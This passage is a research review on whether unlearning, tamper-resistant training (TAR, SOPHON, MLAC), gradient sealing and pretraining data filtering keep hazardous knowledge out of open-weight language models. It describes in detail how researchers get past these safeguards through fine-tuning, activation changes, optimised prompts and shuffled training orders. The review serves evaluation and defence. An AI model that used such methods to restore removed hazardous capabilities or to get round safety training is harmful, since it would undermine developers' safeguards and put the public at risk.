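Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show why a recovery test needs a second test alongside it. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. They added one model published by other researchers, then subjected all 65 to five attacks that only change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

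The next table gives the biology scores for the version of each model with the best balance of unlearning and general ability. The last column is a conversation score out of ten.

| Method | At release | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
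| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

TAR is the only method that stayed near its release score after tampering, but the model it produced could hardly write a fluent sentence. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, in which methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning usually severely damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

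Che and colleagues combine the two concerns in one number:

unlearning score = (fall in the WMDP score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP score − score from guessing)

The formula gives a perfect method a score of 1 and an unchanged model a score of 0. Half of the general-ability measure comes from conversation, because multiple-choice exams can miss a loss of fluency. RR scored highest, at 0.96, and TAR scored 0.09. But the formula measures only the released model, and tampering raised RR's score on hazardous knowledge from 26% to 66%. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo the best current methods within 16 steps.

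Evaluators also have to test the model after fine-tuning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found the reverse of the TAR problem. Under some of their prompt attacks on RMU, the model answered hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly but could not hold a normal conversation. Other attacks restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often confident and wrong. Multiple-choice scores would overstate the danger in the first case, as would fluency scores in the second.

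Rosati and colleagues count a training run as a success for the defender if it breaks the model. This rule suits a general assistant better than a narrow image classifier.

Che and colleagues think that developers of closed models should also run tampering tests. Nobody can try every prompt, so failing to find a harmful one doesn't show that none exists. In their experiments, fine-tuning usually brought back more hazardous knowledge than the best prompt attack did, and it took less computation than the leading prompt searches. They compare tampering tests to testing a building under several times the load it will carry. The analogy fits published weights less well, because fine-tuning is part of their expected use.

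Fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering. Casper and colleagues list several others that can weaken a model's safeguards, including pruning, merging models and storing the weights with less precision. They note that researchers had not yet properly tested tamper-resistant methods against these. At the time, no test suite covered the full range of tampering.

### Low probability leaves the gradient open

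According to Li, Wang and colleagues, models relearn quickly because unlearning only lowers the probability of forbidden answers at the released weights. Fine-tuning follows the gradient from those weights, and nothing in the unlearning loss makes that gradient small.

Suppressing an answer increases the gradient at the model's output. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, just as it is for an image classifier's correct label. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.001 therefore raises the gradient's size from 0.1 to 0.999, so fine-tuning on the forbidden answer starts with nearly the largest output gradient possible. Whether that gradient is effective in restoring the answer depends on the layers below.

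A model with two weights, a and b, shows how much the layers underneath can matter. Its output is a × b × x, and the correct answer is x. Suppose one developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, and another with a = 0 and b = 0.01. Both models output zero for every input, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. With the squared-error loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient for a is −1 in the first model and −0.01 in the second, and the gradient for b is zero in both. After one step with learning rate 1, the first model answers perfectly, while the second outputs only 0.0001 × x.

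Li, Wang and colleagues construct a similar pair of models and prove a general limit on what one step can achieve. Let S be a score for the forbidden skill, g the gradient of the adapter's loss at the released weights, and η the learning rate. Then

gain in S ≤ η × L × ‖Πg‖ + a remainder of order η²

L is the most that S can change per unit of movement in the weights. Π keeps only the part of the gradient in directions that affect the forbidden skill, and the bars denote the length of that part. One small step can improve the forbidden skill by at most the step size times the skill's sensitivity to weight changes times this length.

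The score at release does not appear on the right-hand side, so a developer can reduce it to zero without lowering the limit on the first step. To lower the limit, the developer has to shrink Πg, which is the aim of gradient sealing.

The result is an upper limit, so it guarantees that a small gradient makes the first step unproductive but doesn't prove that a large one makes learning fast. Like the approximation behind gradient collision, it covers only one small step. The proof also assumes that the directions affecting the forbidden skill separate cleanly from all the others, which Li, Wang and colleagues call idealised.

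### The invented authors

Their experiment with facts about invented writers gives the argument some support. The facts come from TOFU, a set of questions and answers that researchers use to test unlearning. Because the writers don't exist, the developer can be sure that the model has not read about them elsewhere.

The team used three separate groups of facts about each of 20 authors. The developer used four facts per author for unlearning, the adapter later trained on eight others, and the team held back the last eight. All the unlearned models kept at least 95% of the original model's general performance.

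RMU and NPO produced the two treated versions whose scores appeared earlier. The score at release did little to predict how much the model would learn. NPO started with a score more than three times as high as RMU's, yet the two gained almost the same amount, 0.214 for NPO and 0.225 for RMU.

In a second test, Li, Wang and colleagues examined where in the model this learning happens. They trained a throwaway copy of the model on the developer's four facts per author and recorded which internal channels (single activations within a layer) changed most. They then reset the model and trained it on the adapter's eight facts. The channels that changed most the first time tended to change most the second time, with a rank correlation of 0.617, and the correlation was positive in all 24 layers. So even without the adapter's data, a developer can partly predict where later learning will happen.

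Blocking those routes helped less than the correlation might suggest. When the team blocked training through the top tenth of channels in each layer, the model learned only 24.35% less, which suggests that a network can learn new facts through many routes. Blocking the same number of random channels reduced learning even less, so the prediction did identify channels that mattered more than most.

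### Hidden knowledge or new learning?

When a model's score on a forbidden subject recovers after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have remained in the weights, with unlearning only stopping the model from expressing it. Or the model may have learned it afresh from the fine-tuning data. The TOFU result is a clear case of fresh learning, because those facts were never in the model and the score measures how well it reproduces the facts it has just trained on. The result therefore shows that an unlearned model can learn a forbidden subject, but not whether RMU or NPO removes knowledge the model already had.

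Łucki and colleagues designed their tests to separate the two explanations. They consider unlearning to have failed if someone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data almost unrelated to the forbidden subject. Neither method could teach the model the missing facts. They applied this standard to RMU, NPO and a version of Zephyr-7B that they had simply trained to refuse hazardous questions. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

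| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Activations altered, weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised prompts, weights unchanged | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ten general biology texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU almost certainly leaves the knowledge it is meant to remove in the published weights. A fairly simple change to the activations while the model was running restored the full original score without altering any weights. The researchers used the original model to help work out this change, but the change was far too simple to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

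An earlier post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that a similar but cruder change recovered much but not all of the knowledge. It proposed that RMU adds junk to the model and also leaves some knowledge out of reach even after the junk is removed. Łucki and colleagues' fuller recovery suggests that most of this remaining knowledge was hidden too.

The optimised prompts also weaken the earlier evidence that RMU resists prompt attacks. Łucki and colleagues used the same kind of search that had failed before, but adapted it to how RMU works. The earlier failure had shown only that a search designed for models that refuse requests works badly on a model that produces junk.

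NPO is harder to judge. Without changing the weights, the best attack recovered about 47% of what NPO had taken away, so at least that much was still there, and a better attack might find more. Training on ten general biology texts brought back about two thirds, though so few texts could hardly have taught the model anything. Training on a thousand brought back all of it, but those texts were still about biology, even though they excluded the forbidden material, and could have taught the model a little that was useful.

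By these measures, NPO hid the knowledge somewhat better than refusal training, and RMU hid it worse, even though refusal training is not designed to remove knowledge. Łucki and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods they tested mainly obscure knowledge, as safety training does.

*Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (Hu et al., 2024) reports a similar result on three benchmarks, where a small and only loosely related dataset could reverse unlearning. The original work on RMU also contained a hint of this. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected general biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but found that unlearning worked better with unrelated encyclopedia articles, because texts close to the forbidden subject led the model to relearn it. Their fine-tuning test is less helpful, because the paper's text describes the fine-tuning data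 as the general computing material while the graph's caption describes it as the hacking material. The general material would point to hidden knowledge, but the hacking material would leave both explanations open.

Rosati and colleagues' table mixes the two effects. Their adapter trained on real WMDP questions, so the models could have learned new biology. The 60% threshold was also higher than the 48.2% that the model without unlearning scored at the start, so passing it took more than recovering what unlearning had removed. Che and colleagues measured 70% on WMDP's biology questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any unlearning, so Rosati and colleagues' way of asking the questions probably understated the model's knowledge, and part of the improvement in the first 30 steps may have come from learning the test's format rather than biology. The table shows how soon an adapter gets a model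 that answers well, but it is a poor measure of what was left in the weights.

Developers need different remedies depending on whether unlearning has removed the knowledge or only hidden it. If the model has to learn the subject afresh, an adapter needs hazardous data, which someone without the right training may struggle to find or recognise. An adapter doesn't need such data to recover hidden knowledge. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, ten harmless biology texts were enough to bring it back in the RMU model, and an adapter could do this by accident while fine-tuning the model for a biology course.

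## Can a model be trained to resist later learning?

Standard unlearning changes a model's answers at release but does not account for later fine-tuning. A developer can instead simulate that fine-tuning during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the restricted task, measures how well the copy does, and adjusts the original so that the next copy does worse. Researchers have tried this on a tiny language model, image models and an eight-billion-parameter language model. It works well against fine-tuning that resembles what the developer simulated, and much less reliably against other fine-tuning.

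### Practising against a simulated adapter

The objective has two levels. On the inner level, a simulated adapter starts from the developer's weights θ, takes K ordinary training steps on restricted data and ends at new weights A(θ). On the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

total loss = retaining loss at θ + λ × average blocking loss at A(θ)

The retaining loss measures errors on the intended task. The blocking loss is low when the fine-tuned copy does badly on the restricted task, and the average runs over simulated adapters with different data or settings. Training repeats five steps:

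1. Copy the current weights.
2. Choose a simulated adapter and fine-tune the copy for K steps on restricted data.
3. Compute the blocking loss of the copy on other restricted examples.
4. Work out which change to the original weights would have made that loss lower, and combine it with the gradient of the retaining loss.
5. Update the original, discard the copy and start again.

The fourth step is the hard one, because the starting weights affect every later training step. For a single step, the exact gradient for the original weights is the gradient at the copy's new weights multiplied by (1 − η × Hessian), and each extra step adds another such factor. The two larger methods below, SOPHON and TAR, leave these factors out and apply the gradient at the copy's weights directly to the original. Both the loop and the shortcut come from MAML, a 2017 method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine that had the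 opposite aim of finding starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

In the two-weight model from the last section, the output is a × b × x, the correct answer is x, and the developer releases the model with a = 0. One training step moves a to ηb and leaves b unchanged, so the output becomes ηb² × x. The coefficient ηb² grows with b at a rate of 2ηb, because a larger b both lengthens the adapter's step and increases that step's effect on the output. The shortcut treats the step as fixed, so it gives a rate of only ηb. The developer would still shrink b, but the calculation leaves out the benefit of slowing the adapter down, which is the developer's aim. Large networks have no such simple formula, and Deng and colleagues accept that the approximation may make SOPHON less accurate.

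### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues introduced this kind of training to block harmful uses of language models. They wanted BERT-Tiny to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), keeps tuning the simulated adapter's final layer and learning rate in the adapter's favour, so the model is trained to resist an adapter that improves during training.

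The simulated adapter took up to 16 steps, while the real one took up to 1,000 and tried 50 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per step) and which layers to leave unchanged. Henderson and colleagues let the adapter choose among these settings using the full evaluation data. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of data.

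The protected model learned to identify gender about as well as a randomly initialised network, which is the from-scratch ceiling, however many examples the adapter had. An older method, which removes information about gender from the model's current features without simulating any training, had no visible effect after fine-tuning. Since that method is nearly the same as MLAC with zero simulated steps, the protection seems to come from the simulated training.

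This is a strong result on a very small problem. The developer and the adapter drew on the same dataset and used standard fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues picture the protected weights as being in a dip in the loss that is hard to escape with ordinary training on the harmful task. They expected that better methods could escape it, but thought the adapter would then lose part of the benefit of pretraining. They left tests of larger models and other forms of fine-tuning to future work.

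### SOPHON

Deng and colleagues extended the approach to larger image models. In their main experiment, they pretrained a classifier with 54 million weights on ImageNette and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10. Their method, SOPHON, alternates between simulated fine-tuning on the restricted domain and ordinary training on the intended one. Each simulated fine-tuning run takes 50 steps with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size. Some runs keep the classifier's last layer, and others replace it.

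SOPHON's two blocking losses for classifiers differ in how much they block. The loss that rewards wrong labels needs labelled data and targets a single task. For photographs of faces, it could block guesses about race and leave other classifications alone. The loss that rewards equal probabilities needs only the photographs and suppresses every classification of them.

After 20 passes over the CIFAR-10 training data (5,000 steps), the unprotected classifier reached about 85% accuracy and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The SOPHON classifier reached between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers were replaced or retrained; guessing would give 10%. Protection lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. Deng and colleagues got similar results with four other network designs and four other restricted datasets. They also protected an image generator against adaptation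 to faces. After 20 passes, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

These figures all come from one optimiser. With it, an adapter would do better to discard the protected weights and start from scratch. Deng and colleagues also tried four other optimisers. With three of them, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so they continued for another 30, and average accuracy reached 49.8%, 75.6% and 78.8%. The two higher figures are well above what the adapter could get from scratch, although the extra accuracy took about ten times as much training. In the 49.8% case, the standard deviation across five runs was 32 points, which suggests that some runs recovered and others stayed stuck.

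The run that reached 75.6% used Adam, as SOPHON's own simulations had, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't explain the failure. The simulated adapters stopped after 50 steps, whereas this one continued for 12,500. SOPHON's protection took far less effort to break on Hong and colleagues' benchmark, though it may not have had enough training there.

### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the method to a modern language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their version, tampering attack resistance (TAR), restricts hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, with a separate model for each subject.

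TAR begins with unlearning similar to RMU, but with a separate random vector for each token. This stage alone lowered the model's WMDP biology score to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning brought the average back to 61.6%. TAR introduces the simulated adapters only after this stage.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of blocking loss mattered a great deal. They first tried to maximise the adapter's own cross-entropy loss, as MLAC does. The model learned to make that loss spike in the adapter's first few steps, but it then fell and stayed low. They then maximised entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this loss, the copy eventually stayed close to random output for all 64 simulated steps. They describe their aim as keeping the adapter's loss flat at a high level, not just raising its starting point.

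The retaining loss has two parts. One is the usual loss for predicting ordinary text. The other penalises any change in the model's activations on that text from their values after the first stage.

They tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 500 steps. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the share of weights changed. The first column of scores below gives accuracy on MMLU, excluding questions related to the restricted subject. The others give WMDP accuracy.

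| Subject | MMLU, before → after TAR | TAR at release | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% → 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 70.5% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 46.4% |

TAR resisted the attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. A weaker setting kept the biology model's MMLU score at 62.5%, but the average score after attacks rose to 39.9%. The full loss of ability is probably greater than the drop in MMLU, since Che and colleagues found in their tests of TAR that the model could barely hold a conversation.

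The same approach did much less to protect refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained another version to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Across five attacks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 72.5% to 63.9%, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

### What the simulations cost

The number of simulated training steps roughly indicates the work involved. Each total below is the number of updates to the original model multiplied by the number of simulated steps per update. SOPHON ran three simulated adapters at a time.

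| Method | Model | Updates | Steps per simulated adapter | Total simulated steps | Real attack in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | BERT-Tiny | 50,000 | up to 16 | up to 800,000 | up to 1,000 steps |
| SOPHON | Image classifier, 54 million weights | 800 | 50 | 120,000 | 5,000 steps |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 750 | 64 | 48,000 | 500 steps |

A TAR developer simulates almost a hundred times as many steps as the usual attack takes. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Deng and colleagues used three. Pretraining a large model takes much more computing power, but Tamirisa and colleagues say that larger models will need more efficient methods.

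TAR saves computation by getting many simulated adapters from a single run. It treats the copy of the model after four steps, eight steps and so on as the work of different adapters. Within each update, these adapters differ in how long they trained but share the same data and settings.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated attack steps, then fine-tuned each for 1,000 steps on hazardous biology. Versions trained with more simulated steps resisted for longer, as shown by how long the fine-tuning loss stayed high. With 64 simulated steps, resistance lasted well beyond step 64, so the method does generalise to attacks longer than those simulated in training, though how much longer is less certain.

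### The re-test of TAR

Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues tested TAR independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their co-author Peter Henderson had previously worked on self-destructing models. Tamirisa and colleagues describe and reply to two of the findings from this evaluation in an appendix to the revised TAR paper.

The re-test showed that TAR's resistance after about 1,000 steps depended on the order of the adapter's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to their software, where a standard library had been ignoring the random seeds they set and using a default one. Every order of examples in their tests had therefore already appeared in the model's simulations, which made the tests easier than intended.

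They corrected the fault and ran a 1,000-step attack five times, shuffling the data differently each time. The adapter's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, but after that the results differed between runs. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports averages over three seeds.

The other problem was that prompts could extract restricted knowledge from the first TAR model without any change to its weights. The data meant to preserve general ability contained a large amount of the forbidden material, so the developers were training the model to keep some of what they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data, retrained the models with the same settings and report that the weakness is gone.

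The reply deals well with the second problem. The first is harder to dismiss as a bug, because correcting the software made the tests accurate but did not make the model more resistant. Shuffling the data differently takes no special skill, and someone who tries a few seeds and keeps the best result will do better than the average of three.

Even the claimed 500 steps of resistance depend on the attack. In relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, a published TAR model failed much sooner at some learning rates.

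### Why some adapters get through

Simulated training lowers an average over the adapters that the developer thought of. The real adapter isn't an average. They can try several methods and keep whichever works best:

what the developer reduces = average recovery over simulated adapters

what the adapter gets = highest recovery over every method they can afford to try

A model's average score across attacks can be low while its highest score is high. Suppose 25 attacks each leave a model at 25% and one brings it to 70%. The average is below 27%, but anyone who finds that one attack has a model that scores 70%.

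While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that one two-stage form of fine-tuning, which their simulations had not included, brought the biology score back to an average of 58.7%. After they added a 64-step version of it to the simulations, the score under the full 500-step version fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. That is reasonable, but developers can't patch weights that people have already downloaded, so the patching has to be complete before release.

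The finished model still didn't consistently resist parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, or fine-tuning at some learning rates outside the range it had trained against. Tamirisa and colleagues think future work could easily fix these problems. Casper and colleagues are less confident. They note that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a more varied set might give broader resistance. But they also say it may be impossible to make some knowledge inaccessible through training after pretraining. Nobody yet knows which attacks a test has to include and which are redundant, so a developer can't tell when the set is varied enough.

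Training a model to resist a range of fine-tuning methods may not be enough either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in the weights can fail without any fine-tuning.

### Gradient sealing

Gradient-sealed unlearning, which Li and colleagues proposed in September 2026, also fine-tunes a copy of the model, but only once. The developer uses the copy to find the parts of the network that change most during learning, then makes those parts of the original hard to train. This avoids simulating thousands of attacks and computing the second derivatives needed to penalise gradients directly.

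The method works on gates, which are components in every layer of models such as Llama and Qwen. For each token, a gate multiplies the incoming activations h by its own weights w and adds up the results to get a single number, u. It then applies a function called SiLU:

SiLU(u) = u ÷ (1 + e^(−u))

When u is large and positive, the output is close to u. When u is very negative, the output is close to zero and hardly changes as u changes. This matters for training because the gradient for the gate's weights is

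c × (slope of SiLU at u) × h

where c depends on the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4 and about −0.001 at u = −9. A gate at −9 therefore passes on roughly one five-hundredth of the gradient that it would pass on at zero, if everything else stays the same.

The procedure has four stages. It requires a proxy set, a sample of restricted material that the developer uses in place of the data someone will later use to adapt the model.

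1. **Learn.** Fine-tune a disposable copy briefly on the proxy set. In the more detailed experiments this took 100 steps.
2. **Compare.** Give the copy and the original the same text and record u at every gate in both. A gate's score is the average amount by which learning pushed u upwards. Downward moves count as zero, so they can't cancel out upward ones.
3. **Select.** Choose the layers with the largest total shift for their size, and then the highest-scoring gates within them. The detailed experiments used 5% of the gates in two or four layers.
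4. **Seal.** Discard the copy, return to the original weights and train them on three losses together. One suppresses the forbidden answers, another preserves ordinary performance, and the third is the seal.

The seal loss for one gate and one token is

seal loss = (u − τ)² if u is above τ, and 0 otherwise

Here τ is a negative threshold. If τ is −4, a gate at −1 has a loss of 9, a gate at −3 has a loss of 1, and a gate at −5 has none. Training pushes the selected gates down until they reach the flat part of the curve.

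The case for this design rests partly on a rank correlation of 0.617 that Li and colleagues found in experiments with invented authors. Those experiments ranked channels by how far they moved in either direction, but the finished method counts only upward moves. The developer's and adapter's facts were also about the same twenty authors, so the correlation doesn't show that a proxy set would predict learning about different people.

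The seal may reduce learning by less than the 24.35% seen in the same experiments. That reduction came from blocking channels completely in all 24 layers, while the seal covers fewer gates in fewer layers and only discourages them from passing on gradients.

Measurements inside a sealed two-billion-parameter Qwen model confirm that the seal is partial. On the adapter's data, the average size of the slope at the selected gates fell from 0.40 to 0.31, and only about 3% of the readings were −4 or lower. After ten passes of fine-tuning on the forbidden facts, the average rose to 0.37.

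### How well the seal held

Li and colleagues tested the method with six models on TOFU's invented authors. The adapter trained on ten facts about each of twenty authors. In one version, the developer had ten other facts about the same authors, and in the other, exactly the facts the adapter would use.

The score is extraction strength, the share of an answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake. Each cell below gives the score after five passes over the data, followed by the highest score the model reached in ten passes while keeping at least 90% of its general performance.

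| Model | No defence | Sealed using other facts | Sealed using the adapter's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 16.3% / 50.1% | 12.4% / 27.9% | 8.3% / 20.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 19.4% / 50.8% | 19.9% / 3.8% | 9.4% / 2.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 19.6% / 53.7% | 18.0% / 86.2% | 8.9% / 2.6% |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.7% / 6.8% | 4.4% / 5.0% | 3.1% / 4.0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 26.4% / 66.1% | 21.8% / 59.4% | 9.3% / 30.7% |
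| Qwen, 9 billion | 90.9% / 98.5% | 92.9% / 98.4% | 45.1% / 96.1% |

Gradient sealing came first or second among the nine defences in 34 of 36 comparisons. But in the more realistic test, with other facts about the same authors, its margin over no defence was often small. On the largest Qwen model it made no useful difference. The results in the last column are better, but they depend on having the adapter's data in advance, which a developer can't normally obtain.

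The second number in each cell, the highest usable score, is a weak basis for ranking defences because it can change sharply depending on when a model loses more than a tenth of its general performance. The sealed three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.9% after five passes, but its highest usable score was 3.8%. It must have crossed that threshold by the fifth pass, so the 19.9% didn't count. This loss does protect against misuse if the adapter needs a capable model. On the eight-billion-parameter model the pattern reversed, and the sealed version reached a usable 86.2% while the undefended one reached 53.7%, probably because the undefended model lost general ability sooner.

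Most of the closer analysis used the two-billion-parameter Qwen model, an unfortunate choice because the attack on it hardly worked. Li and colleagues chose one learning rate for each model by testing it on the undefended version. For this model they used a tenth of the rate for the largest Qwen, and ten passes over the training data raised the undefended model's score only from 6.0% to 6.9%. The sealed model scored lower throughout, but it rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, more than twice the undefended model's gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the seal slows learning, which was its purpose.

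Tests that removed one part of the method at a time give it some support. Over the first five passes, the sealed model averaged 4.2%, and a version without the seal averaged 5.0%. Sealing randomly chosen gates gave 5.2%, so choosing the right gates seems to matter, though each figure comes from a single run.

The second benchmark was WMDP, where the model, Zephyr-7B, already had the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used half of each collection of hazardous documents for the defence and the other half for the attack, which lasted 150 steps. In the table, the number before the slash is the accuracy after 125 steps, and the number after it is the highest accuracy at any checkpoint where the model kept 90% of its general knowledge.

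| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.4% / 66.0% | 43.8% / 44.1% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% / 35.0% | 30.2% / 30.9% |
| RMU | 34.8% / 34.2% | 32.5% / 32.6% |
| RepNoise | 35.7% / 35.7% | 35.0% / 34.4% |
| NPO | 36.4% / 36.5% | 31.1% / 33.2% |
| GradDiff | 37.7% / 37.9% | 33.7% / 35.5% |
| NPO-SAM | 38.5% / 38.5% | 35.6% / 35.0% |

The sealed model stayed about 31 points below the undefended one in biology, but ordinary RMU, which has no protection against fine-tuning, did almost as well. The 0.7-point difference between them after 125 steps is smaller than the expected error on a test of 1,273 questions.

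RMU's good result also suggests that the attack was weak. In Li and colleagues' test, RMU stayed at about 35% when attacked with documents from the hazardous collection itself. Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6% by fine-tuning it on ten general biology texts. Passing a test that RMU can also pass is little evidence that gradient sealing would survive a more effective attack.

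Every attack in these experiments was standard fine-tuning of all the weights, with one random seed and one learning rate for each model. Li and colleagues did not report tests with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, other optimisers or a range of learning rates, all of which had exposed weaknesses in earlier defences. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the seal. They expect the method to need a broader proxy set when the attacker's data differs more from the developer's. They leave other kinds of training after release to future work.

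## Is knowledge harder to restore if the weights never held it?

Unlearning, TAR and gradient sealing all start from a pretrained model, which may already know the forbidden subject. A developer can instead keep the subject out of the weights, or confine it to a part of the network that is easy to delete. This usually makes the knowledge harder to restore. In direct comparisons, recovery took about 1.5 to 13 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after RMU.

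Adaptation can't expose knowledge that the weights never held, but it can still teach the model the subject. Rosati and colleagues' test on BERT-Tiny showed that this can be quick.

### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

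The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology collected for WMDP. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main pretraining data.

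A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on this test, and their general knowledge and common sense showed no decline.

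The attack trained each model on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise their biology scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking (labelled RR in the earlier tables).

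The 10,000 steps are not directly comparable with the 30 or 40 steps in Rosati and colleagues' table, because their adapter trained on questions in the same format as the test, while this one trained on scientific papers. The main attack also used only one learning rate, and researchers found in October 2026 that rescaling the weights changes how resistant these models look.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. They think data may be the real bottleneck. Their tests used a ready-made collection of relevant papers, and they estimate that assembling a good one could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

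### Leaving out single tokens

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Only about 23% of the documents in their training data contained no medical tokens. When a classifier marked whole documents as medical, about half the tokens in those documents were not medical.

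The researchers trained a classifier to judge each token from the text on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces each medical token with a meaningless placeholder.

For the largest model in this work, removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. An unfiltered model could have reached the same medical loss with one seven-thousandth of the pretraining computation. The slowdown measures how little the model knows about medicine at release, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards.

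To measure how much training it takes to restore the medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many and removal took 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a medical loss about three times that of the removal model, but most of the difference disappeared within a couple of steps.

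The removal model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. Both it and the loss-masking model gave mostly useless answers to health questions. For example, one answer from the loss-masking model listed bullying and peer pressure as causes of botulism. Removal also made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions. It refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests, whereas the document-filtered model began refusing ordinary requests too.

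The filter was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford trained the model on unfiltered data for the first 40% of pretraining before they began masking.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Any filter misses some documents, and a model learns from the ones that get through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train the model on the unwanted text but steer what it learns into a small set of weights, which they delete after training. In their main test, they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia.

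They reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 other internal units. Training then followed three rules:

- On text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
- On text confidently labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
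- On all remaining text, the whole network trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved weights start to specialise in biology early in training. Unlabelled biology text then mostly changes those weights, even though no rule forces it to.

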